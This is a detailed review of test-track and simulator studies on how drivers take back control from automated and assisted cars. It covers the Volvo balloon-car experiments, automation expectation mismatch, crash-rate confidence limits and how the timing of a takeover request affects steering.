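Drivers who got the early request used the additional time to look back and forth for longer before settling on the road. They could put their phone away, check that the automation was off and look around before the car in front moved. Drivers who got the late request had just about finished preparing when the cut-out began.

Most drivers looked at the instrument panel first. Six of the 33 switched off the automation without having looked at the road ahead, as some drivers did on public roads. The six had several seconds to correct that, but would not have if the hazard had appeared sooner.

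### How drivers avoided the obstacle

Everyone steered around the balloon car in time. No one braked hard, and the slowest cars were still doing about 50 km/h.

| Average result | Cruise control | Late request | Early request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering began after the start of the cut-out | 0.47 s | 0.75 s | 0.65 s |
| Time left to the obstacle when steering began | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.52 m/s² |
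| Highest forward acceleration or braking | 0.79 m/s² | 0.94 m/s² | 0.87 m/s² |
| Drivers who reported seeing the obstacle before the cut-out | 15 of 15 | 6 of 17 | 12 of 16 |

Drivers with the late request did slightly worse than the cruise-control group. They took 0.28 seconds longer (95% interval 0.08 to 0.49) to start steering after the cut-out began. At 70 km/h, a car travels just over 5 metres in that time. Their highest sideways acceleration was about 20% greater. A simple t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.03, so this difference is probably not due to chance either.

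An aftereffect therefore remained when drivers had 6 seconds to prepare, but it was small enough that every driver coped when the obstacle appeared 3 seconds ahead. The same delay would matter more if the obstacle appeared only 1 or 1.5 seconds ahead, which the experiment did not test.

Drivers with the early request steered more gently than the cruise-control group, and did so when they were 0.43 seconds further from the obstacle (interval 0.09 to 0.79 seconds). Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that automated driving with an early request may be safer than cruise control.

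But after the cut-out began, these drivers took 0.18 seconds longer than the cruise-control group to start steering, although the interval for this difference just includes zero. They still steered earlier relative to the obstacle because they had already slowed down and so had more time left when the cut-out began. Adding the two averages for each group puts the early-request group about 3.9 seconds from the obstacle at that moment, and the other two groups about 3.3 seconds from it.

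### Which drivers braked early

Pipkorn and colleagues contradict themselves on which drivers braked before the cut-out. In the results, they report that nine of the ten late-request drivers who braked did so before the cut-out, while five of the seven early-request drivers who braked did so after it. In the abstract and discussion, they write that the early request led drivers to brake earlier and that most early-request drivers braked as a precaution.

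The other measurements support the abstract. The early-request group slowed slightly on the approach, while the late-request group's average speed hardly changed. The early-request group also had more time left at the cut-out, as one would expect from earlier braking. Pipkorn later repeats in the thesis that drivers with the early request generally braked earlier.

The two groups are most likely swapped in the results text. If so, nine of the 16 early-request drivers braked before the cut-out, which fits the description of "most" drivers, and only two of the 17 late-request drivers did. Only four of the 15 cruise-control drivers braked, two before the cut-out and two after.

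The timing of the braking matters because the early group's greater distance from the obstacle would be hard to explain if those drivers had braked only after the cut-out. If they braked beforehand, they must have had some reason to be cautious, and the layout of the track gave them one.

### How unexpected the balloon car was

The balloon car was briefly visible well before the cut-out. It first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as participants drove through a curve and over a crest. The car in front hid it again about 8 seconds ahead, when the road straightened.

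The early request came 18 seconds from the obstacle, and drivers took 5 seconds on average to switch off the automation. Most had therefore been driving by hand for about 2 seconds when the balloon car came into view. The late request came 9 seconds from the obstacle, and drivers took 3.4 seconds on average to look at the road. By then, the car in front had usually hidden the balloon car again. The cruise-control drivers steered for themselves the whole time and had ample opportunity to see the balloon car.

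The drivers' later reports fit these timings closely. All 15 cruise-control drivers and 12 of the 16 early-request drivers said they had seen the obstacle before the cut-out, so it surprised these 27 people less than the experiment's design might suggest. The early-request result shows that drivers who have taken over can notice a distant hazard and slow down for it, which is different from reacting well to something that appears without any sign.

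The late-request group gives better evidence on surprise. Eleven of its 17 drivers had not noticed the obstacle before the cut-out or were unsure whether they had. They still avoided it, and the group was only slightly slower than the cruise-control group. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the late-request group, since every cruise-control driver already knew that something was in the road.

The remaining delay may have arisen because the late-request drivers had missed the earlier view of the obstacle, or because they were looking away when the car in front moved. Pipkorn and colleagues favour the second explanation, because many of these drivers began their last unbroken look at the road very close to the start of the cut-out or after it. Either explanation could hold even if automation had not impaired their ability to steer or judge distance.

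Both would still be drawbacks of automation. On an ordinary road, drivers often get an early clue to a hazard, such as brake lights far ahead or a car standing beyond a bend. A driver who is reading will miss the clue and start with less information, even if their reactions are normal. A test with an obstacle that nobody could see in advance would show whether the late-request drivers were slower for any other reason.

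Letting drivers choose their own activities may also have made the effect look smaller, because a third of the drivers in the automated groups were already looking at the road when the request came. Pipkorn and colleagues accepted less control over what people did so that they would behave as they would in a real automated car. This should not distort the comparison between an early and a late request, since the two automated groups had similar numbers of people doing other things. But the result is less informative about a driver who is absorbed in a film or asleep.

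The researchers also left out eight of their 56 recruits, either because data were missing or because the driver did not keep the required distance from the car in front. Drivers at the wrong distance had to be excluded so that everyone faced the same hazard. But if some of them drifted out of position because they were struggling after a takeover, the remaining drivers would look more capable than the full group.

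### Crash rates that the experiment cannot rule out

None of the 33 drivers using automation crashed. This is encouraging, but the true crash rate could still be as high as about 9%, at a one-sided 95% confidence level. If each driver had the same probability *p* of crashing, the probability of seeing no crashes would be (1 − *p*)³³, which falls to 5% when *p* is 8.7%.

If the true crash rate were 5%, an experiment of this size would still produce no crashes about 18% of the time. The upper limit on the crash rate is 16% for the late-request group, which faced the harder task, and 18% for the cruise-control group. The crash counts therefore cannot show that drivers were as safe after automation as in the baseline, and the steering and acceleration data are more informative.

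Adding the 17 drivers from the roadworks experiment would lower the overall limit to about 6%, but their task was easier and they had rehearsed it. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 drivers without a crash. Even 1% would be far too high for something people might do every day.

The result does rule out a very high crash rate. In assisted driving, 28% of drivers crashed when they met the same kind of cut-out, according to *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), a thesis based on the earlier experiments. If the 33 drivers using automation had faced the same risk, the chance of none of them crashing would have been about 1 in 50,000.

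Three of the drivers who received the early request had more difficulty than the crash count suggests. Each took 10 seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two pressed the buttons too briefly or missed them. The third was using a phone and a notebook with both feet up on the seat, and had to put everything away and move her legs before she could drive.

All three drivers took over in time with 18 seconds available, but with 9 seconds they would have reached the balloon car before taking over. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that these drivers would probably have responded too late or crashed in the late-request group.

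Random assignment put all three slow drivers in the group that had enough time. This was partly luck if, as the averages suggest, the timing of the request has little effect on how long drivers take to switch off the automation. Three slow drivers among 33 would all end up in the early-request group about one time in ten. Three in 33 is 9%, so a crash rate near the statistical limit is more than a theoretical possibility for a 9-second request. The sight of an obstacle might have made these drivers hurry, but there is a limit to how fast a driver with both feet on the seat can respond.

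A production car should have some protection against this. Pipkorn and colleagues cite United Nations rules under which an automated car must make its takeover request more insistent after 4 seconds and may begin a safe stop after 10 seconds at the earliest. In their experiment, such a stop would have begun before the slowest drivers had taken over. But if the request comes only 9 seconds before the car reaches an obstacle, a stop that begins after 10 seconds is too late, so the car has to warn earlier or brake for the obstacle itself.

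### The researchers' own reading

Pipkorn draws a stronger conclusion from the two experiments together than either supports alone. Drivers performed much as they did in the baseline once they had time to prepare, so Pipkorn argues that any loss of situation awareness did not have a severe further effect. This is reasonable as long as it rules out only a severe effect. The late-request group's slower and harsher steering is consistent with a moderate effect, and the early-request group may have compensated for one by slowing down.

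The thesis also acknowledges that, unlike in most simulator studies, the request came before the hazard was visible and drivers had a time budget of 9 to 18 seconds instead of 7 or fewer. Separating the effects of these two differences would require comparing two groups with the same total time, only one of which saw the hazard immediately.

Despite these results, Pipkorn recommends that cars offer nothing beyond assisted driving until automated systems can give drivers enough time to take back control. Pipkorn also notes that very long warnings reduce how much drivers can use the automation.

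The experiments have the usual limits of a test track, and all the participants worked for Volvo. Pipkorn and colleagues call for data from everyday driving to find out whether the results hold elsewhere. The experiments show what attentive volunteers can do on a quiet road at moderate speed, and the average owner will probably do worse after months of use.

### Other test-track experiments

The two Volvo experiments appear to be the only test-track experiments in which drivers complete a takeover and then meet a hazard. Several other experiments are similar but test something different, so they do not independently check the main result.

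*Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving* (Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth, 2020) studied professional drivers in an automated Mercedes truck among other vehicles on a German high-speed track. The analysis used data from 20 drivers, who could play a geography quiz on a tablet while the truck drove. In the most critical situation, the truck swerved just as it gave the takeover request.

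The drivers first reacted after 0.81 seconds on average, which shows that people can respond very quickly in a real vehicle when they feel it move in the wrong direction. The experiment shows much less about whether they respond well, because the track's safety rules did not allow obstacles and Lotz and colleagues could not measure the truck's position precisely enough to judge the steering. The drivers also had no time to prepare, so the experiment's timing is closer to that of a typical simulator study than to that of the Volvo experiments.

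Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track*, also studied critical takeovers with little warning. Their work is relevant to emergencies in a real vehicle, but not to whether an early request lets drivers recover before an emergency.

The inspection company DEKRA tested how drivers respond when no warning comes. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* describes the experiment, in which a safety driver in the passenger seat secretly steered the car with a joystick. Participants first experienced either a false alarm or a takeover request with an explanation. Some minutes later, the car began to drift without a takeover request, while the automation was supposedly still in control. Participants had to notice the failure unaided, which makes the test closer to the problem of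 assisted driving.

*Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Safety (CHAD) Study* (Rakotonirainy, Glaser and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful comparison for takeover times. In this Queensland study, 73 members of the public were tested in a Renault Zoe that drove itself around a closed track for 30 minutes. The fastest takeovers took just under 3 seconds, slower ones 4 to 5 seconds, and the slowest 6 to 7. In a few cases, the participant did not take over at all. Most participants chose not to use their phones during automation, so these times came from drivers who were mainly watching the road.

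In a follow-up, participants watched a video on a tablet and answered questions about it while the car drove. Those with two questions took over after 4.9 seconds on average, and those with 21 questions after 6.1 seconds. The slowest driver in each group took just over 19 seconds. Even the early request in the Volvo experiment allowed less time than that, although the Zoe would have slowed and stopped by itself if the driver did nothing.

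No hazard followed these takeovers, so they cannot show how well the drivers would have avoided one. They do suggest that the slow responses of three drivers in the Volvo experiment were not just due to chance. Rakotonirainy and colleagues list takeovers prompted by roadworks among the subjects of their further studies. That would bring the Queensland work closer to the first Volvo experiment, but with members of the public and a car that really drives itself.

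## Drivers who crash because they expect the car to act

None of the 33 drivers who received a takeover request in the balloon-car experiment crashed. Volvo researchers had earlier staged the same cut-out scenario with assisted driving, in which the car gave no request and drivers had to notice the obstacle themselves. In those tests, 21 of 76 drivers hit it, and nearly all of those 21 were looking at the road ahead for the last two seconds before the crash.

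The researchers concluded that these drivers crashed because they expected the car to steer or brake. They call this an expectation mismatch. On this view, whether drivers crash depends mainly on whether they understand that they must act, and less on whether their eyes are on the road or their hands are on the wheel.

The evidence that drivers crash because they expect the car to act is fairly strong in assisted driving. Drivers who trusted the car seem to have noticed the obstacle as early as those who did not, but they steered later. The evidence is weaker for why nobody crashed after a takeover request, because a request also gives drivers time to prepare and puts them back in control of the steering.

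### Thirty minutes of near-faultless assisted driving

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees. Each participant supervised an automated Volvo on a test track for 30 minutes before the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about 3 seconds ahead. The Volvo gave no warning, but participants knew they could override it at any time by steering or braking.

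In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car could drive itself for the whole trip, but asked them to supervise it anyway. The car braked for the obstacle by itself, so nobody could crash. Six people steered, but only one did so before the car braked. Eleven looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. Their trust was reasonable given what the researchers had told them, so we can learn little from this experiment about drivers who know the system's limits.

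In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual stating that they were responsible for safety, and got a reminder if they looked away for too long. The 60 people in the third had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days before the drive. The training included a video of a car failing to detect an obstacle in the road, and explained that the driver must then brake or steer. Half of this group also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than 5 seconds.

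| Drivers who crashed | Balloon car | Rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Written manual, hands free | Not tested | 5 of 16 |
| Training, hands free | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Training, hands on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The reminders made drivers watch the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers in the second and third experiments looked at the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first. But many still crashed, including 16 of the 60 who had been trained.

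Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not noticeably reduce crashes either. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with seven of the 30 trained drivers without it. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel shortly before they crashed. However, groups of 30 are too small to rule out a useful benefit. A simple 95% interval for the effect runs from 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more.

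Drivers in the second experiment also had a hint that the car could make mistakes. Halfway through the drive, it drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or that drivers may regain their trust in the car within 15 minutes. But the car steered itself back if the driver did nothing for long enough, so those who waited may have learned that it would correct its own mistakes.

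### What the drivers said afterwards

Most drivers who crashed said in interviews that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that they needed to act. One had been about to steer around the bag but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". Others explained that the car had driven without error until then. Of the 16 people who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late. Three said they had known early that they had to intervene, so an expectation mismatch does not explain their crashes well.

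In a follow-up, Gustavsson and colleagues found that 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act. Most of those who avoided the obstacle had been unsure whether the car would act or had not expected it to.

Participants also rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, from 1 to 7. Those who crashed gave an average of 6.2, and those who did not gave 3.8. But they gave these ratings after the event, when trust was an obvious way to explain having sat still while the car hit a bag, and drivers who had just grabbed the wheel were likely to say that they had not trusted the car. The ratings would probably have differed somewhat even if trust had not affected what drivers did.

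Some people may also have treated the situation as a test rather than a danger. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Some participants remarked that hitting the target would probably have been harmless, and a safety driver was on board. But in the later takeover-request experiment, on the same track and also with researchers on board, everyone steered around a balloon car. The artificial setting therefore cannot explain the crashes by itself, although it may have made people more willing to rely on the car to act.

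### Noticing the obstacle and waiting

Video recordings give better evidence than the interviews because they do not depend on memory. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the recordings of the 76 drivers whose car had not braked and noted when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. They counted a changed expression, a fixed gaze or a sudden movement as surprise.

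About a third of the drivers who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never steered. None of them braked. The 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle also relied on steering, and only six of them braked.

The comparison between high and low trust is the most informative. It leaves out four drivers who rated their trust in the middle of the scale.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
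|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise, median time before the obstacle | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hand on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Crashes | 21 | 0 |

The two groups showed surprise at about the same time, well before the lead car changed lanes. The obstacle had come into view briefly about 11 seconds ahead, so many drivers had probably seen it then. The drivers with high trust started to steer 0.8 seconds later than the other group, which is about 16 metres at 70 km/h. This delay is consistent with their having seen the obstacle and expected the car to respond to it.

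Comparing obstacles gives some evidence, independent of the trust ratings, that drivers crashed because they expected the car to act. In the third experiment, drivers showed surprise 2 seconds earlier for the balloon car than for the smaller rubbish bag, but they did not steer significantly earlier, and eight of 30 crashed in each case. Seeing the obstacle sooner seems to have done little to help drivers who were waiting for the car to deal with it.

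A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, is consistent with this and includes the manual baseline that the Volvo experiments lacked. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later in assisted driving than in manual driving, and had a lower time to collision. In manual driving, most acted before the hazard became pressing.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the waiting with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and responds when a prediction fails. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows faster and faster. A driver in manual control brakes or steers when the image grows faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake can watch the same growth without alarm, because the prediction doesn't fail until the car fails to brake. With the obstacle 3 seconds away, very little time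 remains by then. The theory fits the timings, but the experiments did not measure anyone's predictions, and the timings fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that drivers just wait for the car to act.

Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust, 25 avoided the obstacle, so high trust does not fully explain the crashes. Those 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, though the difference did not meet the researchers' strict significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.028).

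### Looking away still seems to matter

Victor and colleagues conclude that looking at the road is necessary but not sufficient. Their data show that looking still matters. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.008, Fisher's exact test).

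Most of these glances must have ended before the last 2 seconds, when almost everyone was watching the road. But the lead car began to move aside about 3.5 seconds before the obstacle, so a badly timed glance could have used up much of the available time. The drivers who crashed had also looked at the road less just before the obstacle first came into view. In a further analysis, Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of them had paid little attention to the road during the half-hour drive.

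Some of the drivers who crashed may also have looked at the obstacle without registering it. Ten of the 21 said they had not noticed it before the lead car moved, although their eyes had been on the road when it was first visible. Victor and colleagues accept this possibility but think wrong predictions explain the crashes better. Both explanations could apply to the same driver, since someone who trusts the car has less reason to look carefully.

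### Why nobody crashed after a takeover request

Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 33 drivers who received a takeover request crashed, while 21 of the other 76 (28%) did. If the 21 crashes had fallen at random among all 109 drivers, the chance of none falling in the takeover-request groups would be about 2 in 10,000. Leaving out the drivers who faced a rubbish bag instead of a balloon car raises it to about 15 in 10,000. Assuming a crash risk of exactly 28% gives a lower figure, about 1 in 50,000, but that risk is estimated from only 76 people.

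The drivers who received the late request had been free to read or use a phone until 9 seconds before the obstacle, and most did not recall seeing it before the lead car moved. The assisted drivers were supposed to watch the road throughout, and mostly did so as the obstacle approached, yet they were the ones who crashed. A driver who has not been watching the road but knows that the car has handed over control can apparently be safer than one who is watching and expects the car to act.

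Pipkorn and colleagues think the takeover request made it clear to drivers that they were responsible. After the cut-out, 32 of the 33 said they had understood they had to act. But the 15 drivers with adaptive cruise control received no request, and none of them crashed either, so a request cannot be the only thing that prevents these crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people who have steered for half an hour do not expect cruise control to steer around an obstacle.

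That is plausible, but physical control could explain the same results. The cruise-control drivers and the drivers who had taken over were steering when the obstacle appeared, while the car steered for all the assisted drivers, even those who had to keep their hands on the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers may need to apply some force to the wheel to stay engaged. The experiments changed responsibility and active steering together, so they cannot show which matters more.

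Volvo also ran the experiments separately, with different people and different instructions. The automated drivers had practised taking over several times and expected a request, whereas the assisted drivers had to decide for themselves when the car had reached its limits. The request also changed the timing, because it prompted drivers to prepare 6 or 15 seconds before the cut-out. A better test would give assisted drivers the same alert 9 seconds before the obstacle and randomly assign them to have the steering assistance left on or switched off. If drivers crashed only when the assistance stayed on, the alert alone would not be enough.

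Pipkorn attributes the difference to the type of automation, since the hazard was the same, and argues that carmakers should design assisted and automated driving separately. That advice seems right whichever explanation is correct. The drivers behind the 28% figure crashed while the assistance was still on, so the figure is evidence about supervising a car and does not show that people drive badly after taking over.

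Victor and colleagues think such crashes can be prevented either by building a car that does not rely on the driver at all or by building one that leaves no doubt that the driver is in charge. The second is difficult, since half an hour of explicit training achieved little. Pipkorn and colleagues propose designing assisted driving so that people trust it less, for example by making it keep its lane less precisely, but they recognise that people may switch off a system they don't trust.

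### Surprise events after different training

In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) of Virginia Tech tried to change what drivers expected. They tested 96 people in an Infiniti whose steering assistance could be set to high or low capability. In training, they described the system as having either high or low capability, so the description was accurate for some participants and overstated or understated the system's capability for others.

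Participants first drove on public roads and then on a closed test road, where they took turns texting, watching a video and doing nothing else. Midway through the test-road drive, either the car began to leave its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

Drivers whose training described the system as highly capable took their hands off the wheel more often on public roads, regardless of the car's actual capability. They were also more likely to have their hands off just before the surprise event. However, neither the training nor the car's capability affected how quickly drivers responded to the event.

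This result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that expectations decide the outcome. All the participants had driven the car on public roads by then, and their own experience may have replaced much of what they learned in training. Victor and colleagues suspect that something similar happened to their trained drivers. This result also comes from only about 12 people for each combination of training, capability and event, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

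Several drivers in the Virginia study let the adaptive cruise control slow the car instead of braking for the slow vehicle themselves. This happened in every training group, so people seem willing to wait for the car to act even when their training has played down its abilities. After the surprise, participants watched the road and held the wheel more, but their stated trust did not fall significantly. A scare may therefore change drivers' behavior without much changing their stated trust in the car.

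### When the car does act

Drivers are sometimes right to wait for the car to act. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), researchers from Virginia Tech and Ford tested 36 people aged 30 to 75 in a Wizard-of-Oz car that simulated automated driving. After about two hours on public roads, they moved to a test track, where the car in front braked or swerved to reveal a cardboard box. The participants' car then did the opposite, swerving around the box or stopping in front of it. It began this manoeuvre about 78 metres away, just under 4 seconds at its speed of 20 m/s.

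Only two of the 34 people with usable video took over, and both did so safely. Eleven reached for the wheel or the brake. Most of the others had no hand or foot on the controls, although 22 of the 34 were looking ahead just before the car acted. The manoeuvres were fairly gentle, at about 0.3 g. Many more people intervened in simulator experiments where the braking was harsher or the car was coming to a stop because it could not continue.

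For the first moments after the box appears, a driver in this car sees much the same thing as a driver in the Volvo experiments, although one car is about to avoid the obstacle and the other is about to hit it. Drivers can tell which will happen only if they know what the car can detect or wait to see what it does.

However, the result may overstate people's trust in automation. The researchers had told participants that someone in the back seat had a second set of controls and could take over if necessary, so some may have been relying on that person rather than the car.

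### Obstacles that assisted cars miss

Tests in Chengdu show that real assisted cars put drivers in this position. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) modelled their tests on two crashes from 2022 in which the car gave no warning. On a closed site, they drove two assisted cars from different manufacturers towards stationary targets in eight scenarios, seven of them at 60 km/h.

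Neither car prompted the driver to take over in any test, though both gave collision warnings in some. In nine of the 16 combinations of car and scenario, the car did not recognise the target. Neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. One stopped for a stationary car but the other did not recognise it, so a driver used to one model could have false expectations of another.

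When a car missed the target, the driver had taken control an average of 1.40 seconds before the car would have hit it. Li and colleagues treat this as the limit for a professional driver. They add 2.72 seconds, an average reaction time from earlier research, and conclude that a driver needs at least 4.12 seconds' warning of an obstacle. For a car leaving its lane, they add the same 1.40 seconds to 0.47 seconds, the shortest time between a warning and the car crossing the line, and get a minimum of 1.87 seconds.

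Neither figure is a sound minimum. The researchers had told the drivers that, if the car did nothing, they should wait until the time to collision was 2 seconds or less before stepping in, so the 1.40 seconds mostly reflects that instruction. An average reaction time is also a poor basis for a minimum warning, since many drivers are slower than average. Only two drivers took part, both young and experienced. They knew from their briefing that the car might fail and when they had to step in, so the tests show what the cars missed but not how an unsuspecting driver would respond.

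## Why simulators and test tracks disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Drivers in most simulator studies had to get ready with the hazard already in view, while drivers in the Volvo experiments had several seconds to get ready before the hazard appeared. This difference can explain most of the delay in simulators and a good part of the harsher driving.

In the BMW simulator, some drivers coming out of automation braked and swerved harder than their late start required, so lost time does not fully explain their reactions. The extra force may be a mental aftereffect or a product of the simulator itself. Nobody appears to have tested the same hazard in a simulator and a real car with a baseline in each, so it is unclear how much simulators exaggerate the effect.

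### How preparation uses up time

Three imaginary drivers who meet the same obstacle illustrate Pipkorn's argument. The obstacle comes into view 7 seconds before they would hit it. Each driver needs 1 second to react to an obstacle and 3 seconds to get ready after a takeover request.

1. The baseline driver is already steering. The obstacle appears, and the driver starts to avoid it after 1 second, with 6 seconds left.
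2. The second driver gets the request at hazard onset. This driver has to look up, put down a tablet, take hold of the wheel and switch off the automation while the obstacle approaches. The swerve starts after 3 seconds, with 4 seconds left.
3. The third driver gets the request 6 seconds before hazard onset, is ready after 3 seconds and drives by hand for another 3. When the obstacle appears, this driver reacts after 1 second and has 6 seconds left, like the baseline driver.

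The second driver starts 2 seconds late despite having normal reactions. An experiment that compared only the first two drivers would show a large aftereffect even if automation had not affected anyone's mental state.

The request must come early enough for the slowest drivers. In the third case, someone who needs 10 seconds to get ready, as a few drivers did in the balloon-car experiment, would still be preparing 4 seconds after the obstacle appeared.

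In the 2014 simulator data, drivers who had watched a screen were no slower than drivers who had watched the road. This supports the idea that the delay is mostly physical, because losing track of the traffic should have slowed the drivers watching the screen.

However, a driver who gets an early request has time to recover mentally as well as physically. The good test-track results are therefore compatible with a mental aftereffect that wears off within a few seconds, and are evidence mainly against one that is both large and lasting.

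### How much harder a late driver has to steer

A late start also makes the manoeuvre harsher. Suppose a driver has to move the car sideways by *y* metres in *T* seconds, starting and ending with no sideways speed. The gentlest way is to accelerate sideways at a constant rate for half the time and then decelerate at the same rate. The car moves *aT*²/8 metres in each half, where *a* is the acceleration, so *y* = *aT*²/4. The peak sideways acceleration must therefore be at least 4*y*/*T*².

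For a lane change of 3.5 metres, this gives:

| Time lost to preparation | Time left | Lowest possible peak acceleration | Compared with no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 s | 0.29 m/s² | 1 |
| 2 s | 5 s | 0.56 m/s² | 2.0 times |
| 3 s | 4 s | 0.88 m/s² | 3.1 times |

Losing 2 to 3 seconds out of 7 thus makes the manoeuvre two to three times as harsh, which is similar to the simulator results. Peak accelerations in Gold's experiment were two to three times as high after automation as in manual driving, and Pipkorn and colleagues put the increase in sideways acceleration in the 2015 desktop-simulator experiment at 1.7 times for distracted drivers.

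But the illustration assumes that drivers only steer, that they use all the time they have left, and that the baseline driver loses no time at all. The last assumption is wrong, since manual drivers also need time to react. In Gold's 5-second groups, drivers coming out of automation started only 0.9 seconds later than manual drivers, not 2 or 3. A fairer test uses the time each group actually had left when it started to act:

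| Comparison | Time left, baseline | Time left after automation | Expected ratio of accelerations | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 5 s warning in both groups | 3.8 s | 2.9 s | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Gold, 7 s after automation against 5 s manual | 3.8 s | 4.1 s | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 2014 data, eyes on the road | 5.2 s | 4.6 s | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Balloon car, late request | 2.8 s | 2.5 s | 1.3 | 1.2 |
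| Balloon car, early request | 2.8 s | 3.2 s | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The formula fits the balloon-car experiment well. Drivers who got a late request steered more sharply than the cruise-control group, and drivers who got an early request steered more gently. Both differences were about as large as the drivers' remaining time would require. Automation seems to have affected when these drivers steered but not how well they judged the movement.

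It fits the simulator data poorly, partly because the simulator figures combine braking and steering, while the balloon-car figures cover only sideways acceleration. Stopping from speed *v* with *t* seconds left requires a deceleration of at least *v*/(2*t*). Manual drivers in Gold's 5-second group would have needed about 4.4 m/s² to stop, but their peak acceleration averaged 2.9 m/s², so most presumably changed lanes without stopping. Drivers coming out of automation would have needed about 5.7 m/s² to stop and reached 6.8 m/s². Many of them may have braked hard because they did not know whether the next lane was free.

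If so, part of the gap comes from a different choice of manoeuvre. Lack of time could explain that choice in the 5-second group but not in the 7-second group, which had slightly more time left than the manual drivers. This is some of the better evidence for a mental aftereffect, but the groups were very small, and the larger 2014 dataset has no such gap.

### Taking over late and avoiding late

In *Coming Back into the Loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) found that when drivers took over was largely independent of when they avoided the hazard, which suggests that preparation time is not all that matters. They tested 75 drivers, in five equal groups, in a moving simulator at Leeds. During automation, one group had a clear view of the road, another had the same view while doing a memory task, and a third saw the road through light fog. Thick fog hid the road completely from the other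 two groups, one of which also answered quiz questions on the screen.

After 100 seconds the fog lifted and a symbol warned that the automation was uncertain. Drivers had to decide for themselves whether to take over. In two of the six events, the car ahead braked hard 3 seconds after the warning, and drivers who did nothing within the next 3 seconds would crash.

Drivers with a clear view took over after 3.7 seconds on average, and drivers who had sat in thick fog without a task took over after 4.5 seconds. Yet all five groups began to avoid the car ahead at about the same time, between 4.7 and 5.1 seconds after the warning, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.75). An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that differences in where drivers looked disappeared within 2 seconds of the fog lifting. Three seconds may therefore have been enough for drivers to take in a simple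 traffic situation before anything happened.

Louw and colleagues analysed 124 responses, of which 16 ended in a collision. In all 16, the driver started to act when the time to collision was already below about 3.3 seconds. People who avoid a hazard late are, unsurprisingly, more likely to hit it. The more useful finding is that a long takeover time did not predict a collision, even though takeover time is what most studies measure.

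The choice of manoeuvre also mattered. All 16 collisions happened in the 36 cases where drivers only braked. In the other 88 cases, drivers steered, sometimes after braking, and nobody crashed. At high speed, a driver can still steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop.

Drivers who started braking or steering later also did so more abruptly, much as people do in manual driving. Louw and colleagues conclude that the responses were generally appropriate to the situation, however dangerous it had become. On this view, high acceleration after a takeover mostly indicates that the driver started responding late.

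The experiment cannot show that automation had no effect, because the analysis left out the manual drives. Louw and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Blommer and colleagues in which drivers responded later after automation than in manual driving. Louw and colleagues also excluded 26 responses, including 11 in which the car skidded under hard braking and one in which the driver did nothing, so some of the worst outcomes are probably missing. None of the 13 drivers who took control before the car ahead braked, but started to avoid it only afterwards, had a collision. With so few drivers, this could easily be chance, but it leaves open whether a very early takeover helps.

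### What longer warnings change

Two large reviews from 2019, a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues and a review by McDonald and colleagues, found that drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget. Liang and colleagues report that Zhang's team also found that drivers with a longer budget drove better after the takeover. A 2022 review by Weaver and DeLucia likewise found that the time budget affects both how quickly drivers take over and how well they drive afterward.

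When drivers get more warning, they use only a small part of the extra time to take over. Liang and colleagues list a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues in which increasing the time budget from 3 to 15 seconds raised the average takeover time from 2.1 to 3.1 seconds. In two other experiments on their list, with budgets between 4 and 7.5 seconds, takeover time hardly changed. This leaves drivers most of the additional time to look around and act.

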